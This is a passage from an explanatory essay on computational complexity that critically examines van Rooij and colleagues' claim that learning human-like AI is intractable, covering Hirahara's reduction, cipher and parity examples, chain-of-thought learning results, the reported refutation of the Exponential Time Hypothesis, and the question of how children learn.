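But that class contains easy distributions as well as hard ones. A program can produce bright and dark images by flipping a coin for each pixel, so their distribution is samplable too. Guerzhoy (2026) writes in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* that the proof shows some samplable functions are unlearnable under standard assumptions, which he distinguishes from the headline claim about human-like or human-level language.

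Van Rooij and colleagues have a stronger defence in their view that human cognition is domain-general, meaning that people can bring any belief to bear on any new problem. A chess program works with a fixed board and fixed rules, but a person can play chess, reason about why the opponent has angrily left the room, and later use the incident in a novel. The researchers think that language, reasoning and perception are each domain-general in this sense and can each deal with an unlimited set of situations. On this view, sorting pictures is a poor comparison, because human behaviour includes responses to problems of every kind, and some of those might be as hard to learn as Hirahara's.

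Learning can be easy even when the set of situations is unlimited. There are infinitely many pairs of whole numbers, for example, but a short program can add any pair. The generality of people's abilities is a better reason to expect learning to be hard, but the human distribution describes only what people actually do and how often. A program could fail in every situation that called for an unusual ability and still pass the theorem's test if those situations were rare.

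To make use of their proof's generality, van Rooij and colleagues would have to show that distributions as hard as Hirahara's occur within human behaviour, and often enough to affect the score. The proof has no such step, although someone could try to add one. Guerzhoy finds that sceptical arguments about language models usually fall short of proof at points like this, either because cognitive science is not developed enough or because a worst-case result does not establish anything about typical cases. But he credits van Rooij and colleagues with stating their argument formally, which made the gap possible to find.

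"Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science" also rejects the idea that engineers could build a mind piece by piece. It argues that if modelling each capacity and combining the models were tractable, modelling all of cognition would be tractable too, which would contradict the theorem. This follows only if the theorem already applies to human cognition, so someone who doubts that has no reason to accept the argument.

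Van Rooij and colleagues don't seem to have published a formal reply to Guerzhoy. In *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026), van Rooij and Guest again present the theorem as showing that training AI systems up to human-level cognition is intractable. They stress that human capacities cover unlimited situations across many domains, but they don't discuss whether the proof applies specifically to the human distribution.

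### Does "inevitable" imply a guarantee?

The demand for success on every distribution makes more sense as part of another argument in the 2024 paper, against people who call human-like AI inevitable. Van Rooij and colleagues treat building such an AI as a search for an object in a space of possibilities. They argue that anyone who says this search is bound to succeed in practice is claiming to have a tractable procedure that provably finds the object if it exists. To support that claim, a person would have to prove both that such a procedure can exist and that they have it. Van Rooij and colleagues say that the Ingenia Theorem makes this impossible, so the claim of a "fast track" to inevitable human-like AI is a logical contradiction.

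If an engineer knows only that some efficient computation produces human behaviour, any samplable distribution could, for all they know, be the human one. A guarantee that learning will succeed would therefore have to cover every such distribution. The theorem rules out such a guarantee, at least for programs of limited size and unless NP is contained in BPP. So even if minds are computers and we can collect as much data about them as we like, it does not follow that learning must succeed.

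Real engineers know more than this, including some of the structure that Guerzhoy describes. They can also run a method on human data and measure how well the resulting program does. A guarantee that relied on special features of human behaviour would be compatible with the theorem, but nobody has one. Guerzhoy agrees with the authors that there is no proof that AGI is inevitable, which was already the case before they published their own proof.

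People who call something inevitable also probably aren't claiming to have a procedure that provably works. Sudoku is NP-hard when the grid can be of any size, yet we can be sure that somebody will finish tomorrow's newspaper puzzle because we have experience with newspaper puzzles. As the paper itself describes them, those who call AGI inevitable expect it to arrive if the field keeps progressing at its current pace. This is also an argument from experience. It may be a poor one, since progress can stop, and "inevitable" is a strong word for a forecast, but it doesn't contradict the theorem.

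### Which claim survives?

The proof still supports the claim that, unless NP is contained in BPP, no efficient learner is guaranteed to find a short program that beats chance whenever the distribution is samplable and a perfect short program exists. It doesn't follow that nobody can efficiently learn human behaviour. That could still be true, because the human distribution could be one of the hard ones, but supporting that claim would require evidence about people.

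The difference affects what van Rooij and colleagues can conclude about existing systems. They reason that engineers produce every actual AI either by a tractable procedure or by cutting a longer one short. They say such an AI "necessarily" fails to solve the intractable learning problem, so it must make many errors and deviate substantially from human behaviour. If the problem is to learn from any data at all, the engineers' procedure does fail to solve it. But it might fail only on data like Hirahara's encrypted strings, in which case somebody talking to the resulting chatbot would never notice.

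## Could the proof be repaired to cover human behaviour itself?

A repaired proof would have to show that anyone who could efficiently learn human behaviour could also solve a problem already known to be hard. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, Guerzhoy calls such a reduction conceivable but doesn't claim that one exists. If learning human behaviour isn't NP-hard, no such reduction exists. The first obstacle to finding one is that nobody has defined the human distribution mathematically.

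### Describing the human distribution

A repair needs a stronger condition than "samplable", which fits easy distributions as well as hard ones. One stronger condition is "computable", which Fortnow compares with "samplable". A distribution is computable if an efficient program can also calculate the probability of each next bit, given the bits so far. Suppose we pick a random string x, apply a one-way function f, and output f(x) followed by x. This is easy to sample. But a program that could compute the next-bit probabilities after seeing f(x) could recover x one bit at a time, and so reverse f. So if one-way functions exist, some samplable distributions aren't computable.

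Language models assign a probability to each possible next token, so they can only represent computable distributions. It would help if human behaviour were computable in this sense, but that wouldn't guarantee that a model could learn it. Fortnow's counterexample replaces f with a standard cipher, such as AES, under a fixed secret key. A program that contains the key can compute every probability, but a learner that found such a program from samples would have broken the cipher.

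A description specific to people would need different conditions. It might limit how much a person can hold in mind at once, or require situations to have the statistics of real scenes and conversations. Each condition would rule out some distributions, possibly including all the hard ones. In Guerzhoy's taxonomy of sceptical arguments, one candidate definition of "human-level" language is language that people, even experts checking the reasoning, can't tell from human language. But that definition relies on a human judge, so a proof using it would still need a description of human behaviour.

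The description of human behaviour can't be too exact either, because if it picked out a single distribution, a learner could have the right program built in. A reduction also has to turn every logical formula into its own learning problem, and a single distribution gives only one problem for each n and K. The repaired theorem would therefore have to cover a class of distributions, perhaps those of all the human populations that could have existed, with their different languages, upbringings and memories. It would then show that every efficient learner fails on some possible population, but that population might not be ours.

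### Hard functions inside human behaviour

The proof could be repaired without describing all of human behaviour if one part of that behaviour were provably hard to learn. Van Rooij and colleagues hold that people with pen and paper can in principle compute any computable function, so presumably someone could compute one that is hard to learn.

Suppose a clerk secretly picks 16 positions in a 32-bit string. Given any string, the clerk answers 1 if an odd number of those positions hold a 1, and 0 otherwise. There are about 600 million ways to pick the positions. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, trained a neural network the size of BERT-base, a well-known language model, on this task. After more than two million training steps, it had learned nothing.

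Yet the task is easy, because the clerk's rule is a parity and Gaussian elimination almost always recovers it from about 40 random samples. The impossibility result that Wies and colleagues cite for parities applies only to full gradient descent, which is one way of training a network. The clerk therefore can't serve as the hard case in a theorem about every efficient learner.

A cryptographic hash function looks more promising. It scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody knows a practical way to recover the input from the output, and a learner that saw only inputs and outputs would have little to learn from. But a standard hash function is public, so it can be built into the learner. Guerzhoy makes a similar point about training data, arguing that if people carry out an algorithm this complicated, Python code for it probably exists, and a learner that has the code very likely has a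 tractable problem.

So the clerk needs a secret as well as a complicated procedure. Suppose the clerk encrypts each string with AES under a secret key and answers with the first bit of the result. Cryptographers assume that no efficient program without the key can tell such answers from coin flips. (AES has a fixed size, so a theorem would use a similar cipher whose key grows with n.)

The assumption makes the clerk unlearnable. If a learner could study some of the clerk's answers and return a program that gets about 51% of new ones right, we could use it to tell whether a pile of answers came from the clerk or from a coin. We would run the learner on half of the pile and test its program on the other half. No program will average more than 50% on coin flips, so with enough tests, a score near 51% would show that the answers came from the clerk, which the assumption rules out.

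This argument does not limit the length of the learned program, so the example avoids the size limit K that Hirahara's proof requires. However, the argument relies on a cryptographic assumption, which is stronger than the assumption that NP is not contained in BPP.

Guerzhoy's own example is the one-time pad, which uses fresh secret bits for every message. It is even harder to predict, but it wouldn't help repair the proof. If the clerk adds a fresh random bit to each answer, no program can do better than chance, however long anyone searches for one. Both answers also count as appropriate, because the clerk might give either in that situation, and the 2024 model doesn't allow every behaviour to be appropriate.

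### When the working is in the data

People who calculate on paper leave working behind, and this can change the problem completely.

Suppose the parity clerk works on eight-bit strings and the secret places are 1, 3, 4 and 6. Given 11010010, the clerk adds places 1 and 3 and writes 1, adds places 4 and 6 and writes 1, then adds the two results and answers 0. (As before, 1 + 1 = 0.) Each digit the clerk writes depends on only two earlier ones, so a learner has only 28 pairs of places to try to explain the first digit. For strings of 1,000 bits there are 499,500 pairs, which is manageable, but there are about 10²⁹⁹ ways to choose 500 secret places.

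When Wies and colleagues added steps like these to the training data, the same network learned the 32-bit task easily. Any function that a polynomial-time algorithm can compute breaks down into simple logical operations. They proved that if the training data include the result of every operation, a simple neural network can learn the function with a polynomial number of updates. Without the steps, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some of these functions are so hard to learn that no polynomial-time learner can predict them better than a coin flip by a fixed margin.

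This still works if each step has a small chance of error, because the chance of a wrong final answer is at most the sum of those chances. With 1,000 steps and a 1 in 100,000 chance of error at each, the final answer is wrong at most 1% of the time.

Malach (2023), in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, gave a related result for very simple predictors that produce their working one token at a time. Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, improved on it by using the same rule at every step, as a language model does. They apply this to a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a person calculating on paper. At each step the machine reads one symbol and looks up in a table what to write, where to move and which state to enter next. A machine with ten states and three symbols has a table of 30 entries.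 Each line of a complete record shows one entry, so the learner only has to copy the entries it sees. By their bound, a few thousand records are enough for 5% error with 99% confidence, whether each calculation takes a hundred steps or a million.

The AES clerk example also fails here, because the key can be worked out from one complete record. AES first adds the key to the input, bit by bit. In a four-bit version, if the input is 1100 and the first line of working is 0111, the key must be 1011.

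But these results need very detailed records. The record in Joshi and colleagues' construction includes the machine's internal state at each step. A human clerk would have to write down what they were keeping in mind as well as the marks they made. Most human data contain much less. A published essay usually comes without its drafts, and a list of chess moves doesn't include what the players were considering. According to *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026), supervision of the intermediate steps is hard to get in practice, especially at large scales. Developers still use step-by-step demonstrations when they can get them, and *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (2026) describes training on them as a central ingredient of modern training.

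People also reach the same answer in different ways. Joshi and colleagues left open how much a mixture of such records helps. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) addresses this question and shows that a class of functions can be computationally hard to learn when the steps come from several thinkers, even though it is efficiently learnable when all the steps come from one consistent source. This looks like a better starting point for a repair than secret ciphers, because human data do come from many people. Someone would still have to show that human reasoning contains the kind of mixture that makes learning hard.

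### Does the unlearnable part matter?

Even if the AES clerk never shows any working, the clerk barely changes the distribution of human behaviour. If people encrypt strings by hand in one situation out of a million, a program that fails in all of those situations loses at most a millionth of its score.

One could try to repair the proof by restricting the data to people who are secretly encrypting things. Guerzhoy replies that anyone can make learning impossible by picking a subset of the data adversarially, so the repair also needs an argument that the subset is interesting in itself. That would be difficult here, because even the family of someone who encrypts their answers couldn't predict those answers, and this wouldn't make the family less human.

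Pooling several people makes the example even weaker. Suppose 1,000 clerks with different keys each answer with nine bits, which allows 512 possible answers. For any given string, the clerks will typically give about 86% of the possible answers between them. Each of these is something some human would do, so a program that picks at random usually behaves appropriately.

A serious repair would have to show that more ordinary behaviour is hard to learn, such as understanding a joke or deciding whether to trust someone. The thinking behind such behaviour is mostly unrecorded, so the results about learning from a full record of the steps don't show that it is easy to learn. But the brain didn't evolve to hide its methods from observers, and I know of no evidence that everyday judgement works like a cipher.

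### Learners with built-in assumptions

In the parity example, the network took two million training steps, and Gaussian elimination used 40 samples on the same task. Unlike the network, Gaussian elimination assumes that the rule is a parity. The assumptions a learner brings to the data are called its inductive bias. Convolutional networks, for example, look for the same small patterns all over a picture, and researchers believe that this makes them easy to train on photographs.

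The No Free Lunch theorem explains why every learner needs some bias. If all possible rules from inputs to outputs are equally likely, every learner does on average only as well as guessing on inputs it hasn't seen.

In the soup example, suppose a learner has seen that guests who aren't hungry decline in any weather, and that hungry guests accept when it's dry. It has never seen a hungry guest on a rainy evening. The data fit both a rule under which this guest accepts and one under which the guest declines. If both rules are equally likely, either prediction is right half the time. Most people would still predict that the guest accepts, because they expect hunger to matter more than rain. That expectation is an inductive bias, and it works because some rules are more likely than others in the real world.

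The theorem doesn't imply that human behaviour is unlearnable, because it averages over every possible rule, and almost none of these has a short description. There are 2^(2¹⁰⁰) rules for giving yes-or-no answers to 100-bit strings, but fewer than 2^1,000,001 of them have a program of at most a million bits. The theorem also applies equally to learners with unlimited computing time. The Ingenia Theorem does concern computing time, and it applies even when a short, fast program fits the data.

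Guerzhoy accepts that inductive bias isn't directly an issue for the original proof, which covers learners with any bias because it lets the distribution vary. A proof about human behaviour couldn't let the distribution vary, so it would have to show that no bias makes human behaviour easy to learn, including biases nobody has thought of yet. Guerzhoy concedes that engineers may never find a good bias for AGI, but nobody has proved that they can't.

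### What a repaired theorem would prove

Always giving the same answer probably meets the original standard on human data, so a repaired theorem would need a stricter standard, such as 99% appropriate behaviour. It therefore couldn't support the 2024 paper's claim that even a slight likeness to people can't be achieved.

With a higher bar, a theorem about a class of possible human populations would come closest to the paper's conclusion. It would at least be about people. It would show that no learning method is guaranteed to work on every population in the class, but engineers could still succeed with the one population that exists.

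The AES clerk gives a result about actual behaviour without needing a size limit. If enough people behaved like the clerk without showing their working, the example would prove that no efficient learner can predict human behaviour perfectly. But a program could get all of these answers wrong and still hold a conversation, write a novel or do a job as well as a person.

A theorem about one kind of inductive bias could also be true and useful. It might show that gradient descent can't learn some ordinary human ability from the available data, which would give engineers a reason to change their method or collect different data. The 2024 paper instead claims that no method, present or future, would help.

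## Does NP-hardness limit learning at the scale of human life?

Even a proof that covered human behaviour would only show how a learner's work grows as situations get longer. Van Rooij and colleagues also draw a conclusion about situations of the length people actually face. They accept that small cases may be solvable in practice, but write that any attempt to scale up to real-world complexity "will necessarily consume an astronomical amount of resources", meaning both time and samples.

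According to *How the curse of intractability can be cognitive science's blessing* (van Rooij, 2015), an algorithm that needs about 2ⁿ steps and runs at 1,000 steps per second takes 12 days for n = 30 and 35,000 years for n = 50. A computer a million times as fast would finish n = 50 in 13 days but would still need 37,000 years for n = 70. In *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, van Rooij and Guest write that the sun will die out before anyone creates AGI through machine learning.

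The claim about samples doesn't follow from the proof. In the proof's hard instances, as in Valiant's model, the obstacle is time, not data. The time a learner needs depends on how fast the work grows with the size of the problem, and the theorem rules out only polynomial growth.

### From growth to a fixed size

If a problem has no polynomial-time algorithm, then every algorithm for it eventually takes more than n², n³ or any other polynomial number of steps on some inputs of size n. This could first happen at n = 50 or at n = 10⁵⁰. An algorithm that took n³ steps on inputs up to a trillion bits and 2ⁿ steps on longer ones would not run in polynomial time, but nobody would notice in practice. To draw a conclusion about a particular input size, we need the actual constants, which NP-hardness doesn't give us.

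*A Note On Tractability and AI* (2013) treats the finiteness of human intelligence and all real computers as an immediate objection to applying complexity theory to the mind. Finite problems can still be hopeless in practice, though. A program for the guard puzzle could store the answer for every building of up to 100 rooms and look it up at once, but there are 2⁴⁹⁵⁰ such floor plans, so nobody could build the table. We can't determine which finite problems are hopeless from NP-hardness alone.

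Cryptographers estimate how hard a problem is at a fixed size. For AES with a 128-bit key, the best published attack that recovers the key takes about 2¹²⁶ steps, and confidence in the cipher comes from decades of failed attempts to do much better. No comparable figure exists for AI-by-Learning with situations of 1,000 bits, or of any other length.

### Between polynomial and exponential

Many rates of growth lie between the two. The table gives the number of steps for four rates and how long those steps take at a billion per second. Logarithms are base 2.

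| Steps | n = 100 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| n³ | 1 million (a thousandth of a second) | 10¹² (17 minutes) |
| n^(log log n) | 290,000 (less than a thousandth of a second) | 8 × 10¹⁴ (10 days) |
| 2^√n | 1,024 (a millionth of a second) | 1.3 × 10³⁰ (40 trillion years) |
| 2ⁿ | 1.3 × 10³⁰ (40 trillion years) | 2 × 10³⁰¹⁰ |

Only n³ is polynomial, yet at n = 100 the cubic algorithm is the slowest of the first three, and 2^√n exceeds n³ only once n reaches about 850. At n = 10,000, an algorithm that takes n^(log log n) steps is still usable, but one that takes 2^√n steps is hopelessly slow.

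The remark about the sun therefore depends on how fast the number of steps grows with n. The sun has about five billion years left. In that time, a machine that performs 10¹⁸ steps per second, roughly the speed of the fastest supercomputers, could finish a task that takes 2ⁿ steps only up to n = 116. If the task took 2^√n steps, the machine could finish it up to about n = 13,700.

Some NP-hard problems have algorithms of this intermediate kind. The guard puzzle is NP-hard even if all the rooms are on one floor. In the late 1970s, Richard Lipton and Robert Tarjan proved that such a floor plan with n rooms can always be split into two separate parts, each with at most two thirds of the rooms, by removing at most a constant multiple of √n rooms. A program can try every way of placing guards in the removed rooms and, for each one, solve the two parts independently, splitting them again in the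 same way. This takes about 2^(c√n) steps for some constant c.

In their earlier paper on rational analysis, van Rooij and colleagues wrote that all algorithms for an NP-hard function need exponential time, assuming only that P ≠ NP, which is too weak an assumption to support the claim. A year later, van Rooij wrote more carefully that such algorithms need more than polynomial time on infinitely many inputs, and gave 2ⁿ as an example.

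### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Theorists needed a further assumption to get from "more than polynomial" to "exponential" time. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi introduced the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which holds that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables. In *CSE 599I Course Notes*, Beame (2024) described exponential hardness as a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP, but still a reasonable one, because fifty years of work had barely improved on brute force.

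The hypothesis is false. On 16 October 2026, an internal research model at Anthropic found an algorithm that refutes it. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), the model needed 14 million tokens of output and no human input. OpenAI announced its own refutation later that month. Both algorithms can also count a formula's solutions, which is harder than deciding whether one exists. Both companies produced proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali soon posted simpler versions, and Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reported another a month after the announcements.

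Lance Fortnow gives OpenAI's running time in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity. Apart from a polynomial factor, the algorithm takes

2^(O(n log log n / √(log n)))

steps. The exponent grows more slowly than n, but only just. If we set the hidden constant to 1, the formula is no better than 2ⁿ at n = 65,536, and the exponent falls to half of n only when n reaches 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷. The real algorithm is much further from practical use. Besides the threshold of 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ for the best version, Szeider calculated that the version in the main text of OpenAI's paper is plain exhaustive search on any formula with fewer than 2^(10¹⁰) variables.

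The new algorithm doesn't speed up every problem in NP. Fortnow points out that it gives no improvement for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour of n cities and still takes roughly 2ⁿ steps, or for Subset Sum, which takes roughly 2^(n/2). Translating either problem into 3-SAT produces a formula with far more variables than the original had cities or numbers. If 100 cities become 10,000 variables, for example, a modest reduction from 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps still leaves far more than the 2¹⁰⁰ needed to solve the original problem directly. A subexponential algorithm for everything in NP would need 3-SAT to take only 2^(n^o(1)) steps, where the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of n, and OpenAI's result is far from that.

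A reduction also weakens a lower bound when its output is longer than its input. Suppose a reduction always turned a formula with n variables into a learning problem with strings of n² bits, so that 100 variables became 10,000 bits. Even if 3-SAT with n variables took 2ⁿ steps, the reduction would imply only that learning with n-bit strings takes about 2^√n steps. So even while most researchers believed ETH, it would not have justified a figure of 2ⁿ for AI-by-Learning.

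The refutation of ETH doesn't affect the Ingenia Theorem, which doesn't use ETH, or the assumption that NP is not contained in BPP. It removes the usual reason for treating "NP-hard" as a synonym for "exponential". It doesn't make human-like AI any easier to learn, and Fortnow stresses that the many results theorists derived from ETH may still be true.

### P versus NP at the end of 2026

Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported on 3 December 2026 that P versus NP was still open. Ten days earlier, Anthropic and then OpenAI had proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP that Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979. It concerns the permanent, a number computed from a square table by picking one entry from each row so that no two share a column, multiplying the chosen entries, and adding up the products for all possible choices. Valiant conjectured that no polynomial-size circuit of additions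 and multiplications can do this for tables of every size.

Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) gives Anthropic's bound, which is that the circuit for a table with n rows needs at least 2^(Ω((log n)^(4/3))) operations, where Ω omits a constant factor. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, calls this "more than polynomial albeit less than exponential" and notes that the best known circuits need about 2ⁿ operations.

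With its hidden constant set to 1, this proved lower bound comes to about three billion operations for n = 10,000, which a laptop can do in seconds. The bound doesn't exceed n³ until n passes 134 million. Computing the permanent of a 10,000-row table may well be hopeless, but this proof doesn't show that it is. Similarly, a proof that P ≠ NP would confirm that 3-SAT has no polynomial-time algorithm, but it might not settle how long a formula with 10,000 variables must take. According to Quanta Magazine, whether the new result has any implications for P versus NP is an open question.

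### How long is a human situation?

Van Rooij and colleagues have a good reason to care about large n. If human cognition is domain-general, as they believe, the relevant context keeps growing, and a method that worked only on short, well-defined situations wouldn't produce anything like a human mind.

An hour of talk is roughly 430,000 bits, far more than any size in the table. If learning took 2^√n steps, it would need about 10¹⁹⁷ of them, and the paper's claim about the sun would be right. If it took n^(log log n) steps, it would need about 6 × 10²³. Meta used some sixty times as many operations to train the largest version of Llama 3.1. The theorem rules out neither rate, so we can't tell whether learning is feasible from the length of human situations unless we also know the rate.

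The number of bits is also a poor measure of difficulty. The figure of 430,000 assumes eight bits per character, whereas Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 that English carries only about one bit per letter. A good compression program could therefore reduce n several-fold. But compressed text looks nearly random, so the shorter situation would be harder to learn from.

Hirahara's reduction has the opposite effect, because it makes the strings very long without making the underlying puzzle larger. In the earlier example, a guard puzzle with 1,000 rooms turned into strings of ten billion bits, as much as four years of talking during every waking hour. For strings of that length, the reduction would guarantee only that learning is about as hard as solving a 1,000-room puzzle. Long situations can be hard for other reasons, but this proof gives little information about how hard.

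### Solving NP-hard problems in practice

In 2006 David Applegate and colleagues found the shortest tour through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved that no shorter one exists. The calculation took about 136 years of processor time, spread over many machines. An algorithm that needs 2ⁿ steps for n points would have taken about 10²⁵⁸⁵⁸ steps. Their program had no better worst-case guarantee, but it used the layout of the points to discard nearly all tours without examining them. Similarly, engineers who check chip designs use programs that can solve logical formulas with millions of variables.

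Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in 1988 that it is NP-hard to decide whether a neural network with three units can fit a given set of samples. Engineers can still train networks with billions of units, partly because a good fit is often easier to find when the network is far larger than the data require.

However, the same programs that handle chip designs fail completely on a much smaller formula that encodes the search for an AES key. Success depends on the problem's structure, and nobody has shown that human behaviour has the kind of structure that would make it practical to learn.

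### When some feature stays small

Parameterised complexity theory makes this idea precise. It measures running time as a function of n and another feature k of the input. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if an algorithm solves it in f(k) · n^c steps, where f can be any function, however fast it grows, and c is a constant that doesn't depend on k. The running time may then grow explosively with k, but for any fixed k it grows only polynomially with n.

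The guard puzzle is a standard example, with k as the number of guards. A solver can start with any unwatched door. One of its two rooms must have a guard, so the solver tries each room and repeats with the next unwatched door. In the row of four rooms with two guards, suppose the solver starts with the door between rooms 1 and 2 and puts a guard in room 1. The door between rooms 2 and 3 is still unwatched. Putting the second guard in room 2 would leave the last door unwatched, but a guard in room 3 watches both remaining doors and solves the puzzle.

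Each choice uses up a guard, so a search with k guards has at most 2^k branches. In a hotel with 10,000 bedrooms, each with one door onto one of 20 corridors, a program needs about 2²⁰ × 10,000 steps, or about ten seconds, to find out whether 20 guards are enough. Trying every arrangement of guards would take far too long. The branching search is feasible because the limit on its branches depends on the number of guards, which is small, and not on the size of the hotel.

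A small feature doesn't always help this much. In the earlier puzzle about mutual friends, checking every group of 20 among 10,000 people means checking about 4 × 10⁶¹ groups. The number of groups grows roughly as n^k, where n is the number of people and k is the size of the group. Theorists used to cite ETH as the reason no fundamentally better method could exist, but they have needed another argument since October 2026.

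Van Rooij has long used parameterised analysis on theories of the mind, and wrote a textbook about it with three colleagues, *Cognition and Intractability* (2019). In her 2015 paper, she suggests that a theory that makes some mental ability NP-hard may be an overgeneralisation, which means it describes the ability correctly but also covers inputs that the ability never has to deal with. She doesn't conclude that people lack the ability or that the theory is worthless. Researchers can look for a narrower version of the theory that is tractable and still fairly general.

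Her advice would apply equally to AI-by-Learning, which covers encrypted strings that no human situation resembles. The formal problem even becomes easy when K is small. If K is 40 bits, there are only about two trillion programs to test, so exhaustive search works however long the situations are. But nobody expects a human-like program to fit into 40 bits, so a useful parameter would have to be something other than K.

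One candidate is the number of details in a situation that affect the response. A guest's decision to decline more soup depends only on hunger, and an hour of conversation may contain only a few remarks that bear on the next one. But if the learner doesn't know which details matter, its search resembles the search for a group of mutual friends. There are about 10²⁶ possible groups of five among 430,000 bits. Learning would be much easier if the relevant details came in recognisable places, such as the last sentence or the name of the person speaking.

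Van Rooij and Guest are pessimistic about finding a feature that works for the whole mind. In *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* they report that existing models of cognition are either tractable but limited to narrow inputs, or general but intractable. This finding covers only the models researchers have tried so far, and it concerns how hard they are to run. A model of how people think may be harder or easier to learn than to run. Neither the authors nor their critics seem to have published a parameterised analysis of AI-by-Learning itself.

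## If learning human-like behaviour is intractable, how do humans come by it?

The most common objection to the 2024 paper starts from children, who learn from a few years of experience to behave like humans in situations of the length humans face. Evolution produced the brain that makes this possible. Learning and evolution are both physical processes, so anyone who accepts computationalism, as van Rooij and colleagues do, has reason to treat them as computations. If learning to behave like a human took an astronomical amount of resources, neither should have succeeded.

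In the Hacker News thread *AGI is far from inevitable*, one commenter called humans "an existence proof" that a learner can pick up language from much less data than language models use. A ten-year-old who has heard two hours of speech a day, at 150 words a minute, has heard about 66 million words. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, over 200,000 times as many.

The theorem concerns computing time, though, and children also need relatively little of that. Estimates of the brain's speed vary by several orders of magnitude, but 10¹⁵ operations per second is a common middle figure. At that rate, a brain performs about 6 × 10²³ operations by the age of 18, a small fraction of the number Meta used to train Llama 3.1. A learner that starts with a newborn's brain therefore needs far less time than the lifetime of the sun.

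### Running, learning and evolving

The objection involves three tasks, which can differ enormously in difficulty:

- running a human-like program, which means taking in a situation and responding to it
- learning such a program from samples of behaviour
- evolving a creature that can learn and behave in this way, through mutation and selection.

Running a procedure can be much easier than learning it, as with the clerk who encrypts strings with a secret key. A laptop that has the key can run the cipher millions of times a second, but cryptographers expect no efficient learner to predict the clerk's answers.

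Van Rooij's "tractable cognition thesis" concerns the computations a mind runs. She set it out in her 2003 doctoral dissertation, *Tractable Cognition*, and developed it in a 2008 article named after the thesis. She argues that minds are physical systems with limited time and space, so a theory of the mind can only be right if it describes something such a system could compute. Suppose a theory holds that shoppers compare every possible basket of goods before they buy. Forty products make about a trillion possible baskets. A shopper who compared a thousand a second would need 35 years, so the theory must be wrong even if it predicts what people buy.

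Many cognitive scientists take "tractable" to mean computable in polynomial time. Van Rooij thinks this is too strict and proposed fixed-parameter tractability instead, since people may encounter only the easier cases of a function that is NP-hard in general.

The thesis is compatible with the Ingenia Theorem, which holds even if every human capacity is easy to compute. But learning is also a human capacity. In her 2015 paper on intractability, van Rooij lists language learning, vision and categorisation as abilities whose inputs are too large for slow algorithms to be plausible. If children learn language tractably, an efficient learner for a large part of human behaviour already exists.

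### What children have that Dr. Ingenia lacks

Van Rooij and colleagues don't seem to have published an answer to the objection about children. One reply that would fit their position is that children start with a great deal of innate structure.

The linguist Noam Chomsky argued for this with examples such as English questions. A child could turn "The man is happy" into "Is the man happy?" by moving the first "is" to the front. The same rule would turn "The man who is tall is happy" into "Is the man who tall is happy?" Children hardly ever make this mistake, although they seem to hear few sentences that would correct it. Chomsky concluded that they start out expecting a different kind of rule. Linguists still dispute how rare such sentences are, and whether the expectation is specific to language.

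Innate structure of this kind is an inductive bias, and children can inherit only a limited amount of it. As another Hacker News commenter pointed out, the human genome has only about three billion base pairs. At two bits each, that is six billion bits, roughly a thousandth of the size of the largest Llama 3.1 model, and much of the genome has nothing to do with the brain. Children also inherit the ability to learn any of the world's roughly 7,000 languages, rather than knowledge of a particular one. A baby born in the Netherlands and adopted in Japan grows up speaking Japanese.

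Newborns seem to learn the behaviour of whichever population they grow up in. This is a problem for one way of repairing the proof, which was to show that every efficient learner fails on some possible human population. The repaired theorem would have to include populations whose behaviour human children couldn't learn, or give the learner less to work with than children get.

Innate structure also can't explain why Ingenia would fail where children succeed. In the 2024 paper, Ingenia can use any learning method, present or future, "magically and at no cost". If minds are computers, whatever newborns use to learn is one of these methods, so Ingenia can use it too.

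The other reply is more promising, because children don't learn from samples of behaviour alone. They can try things out, ask questions and get corrected, whereas Ingenia can only draw samples. A child also knows what hunger feels like, which helps the child understand why a guest accepts more soup. Since the child's brain works much like the guest's, the child can guess what the guest will do by imagining being in the guest's place.

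This would explain how children learn human-like behaviour without contradicting the theorem, but it weakens the claim that Ingenia has an easier job than a real engineer. Real engineers can also give a machine sensors, let it act and have people correct it. If such help is decisive for children, a proof that leaves it out can't put a lower bound on what engineers need.

### What evolution had to find

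Real engineers don't start with a newborn's learning method. They have to find it, or something that works as well, and evolution is the only process known to have produced it. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* (Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2020), which shares three authors with the 2024 paper, studies how hard such a search is. It examines theories that explain why thinking is fast by attributing the hard computation to evolution.

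These theories are a response to the classical view that people choose whichever action has the highest expected value, which is NP-hard in general. Each of them proposes a kind of mind that is easier to run:

- Resource-rationality: people make the best use of limited computing time, with the help of shortcuts that evolution has selected.
- The adaptive toolbox: people use simple rules of thumb that ignore most of the available information and work well enough in the right circumstances.
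- Massive modularity: the mind consists entirely of specialised parts, each of which handles one kind of situation and uses little information.

Rich and colleagues then state evolution's task as a formal problem. The input includes a set S of situations and a score m, between 0 and 1, for how good an action is in a given situation. The task is to find a mind C of the required kind such that

(1/|S|) Σ_{s ∈ S} m(C(p(s)), s) ≥ v_min,

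where p(s) is the situation as the creature perceives it. The left side is the average score of the creature's actions. The threshold v_min can be any number above zero, so the creature needn't be anywhere near perfect. There is also a limit on what the mind may cost to run, which matters only for resource-rationality.

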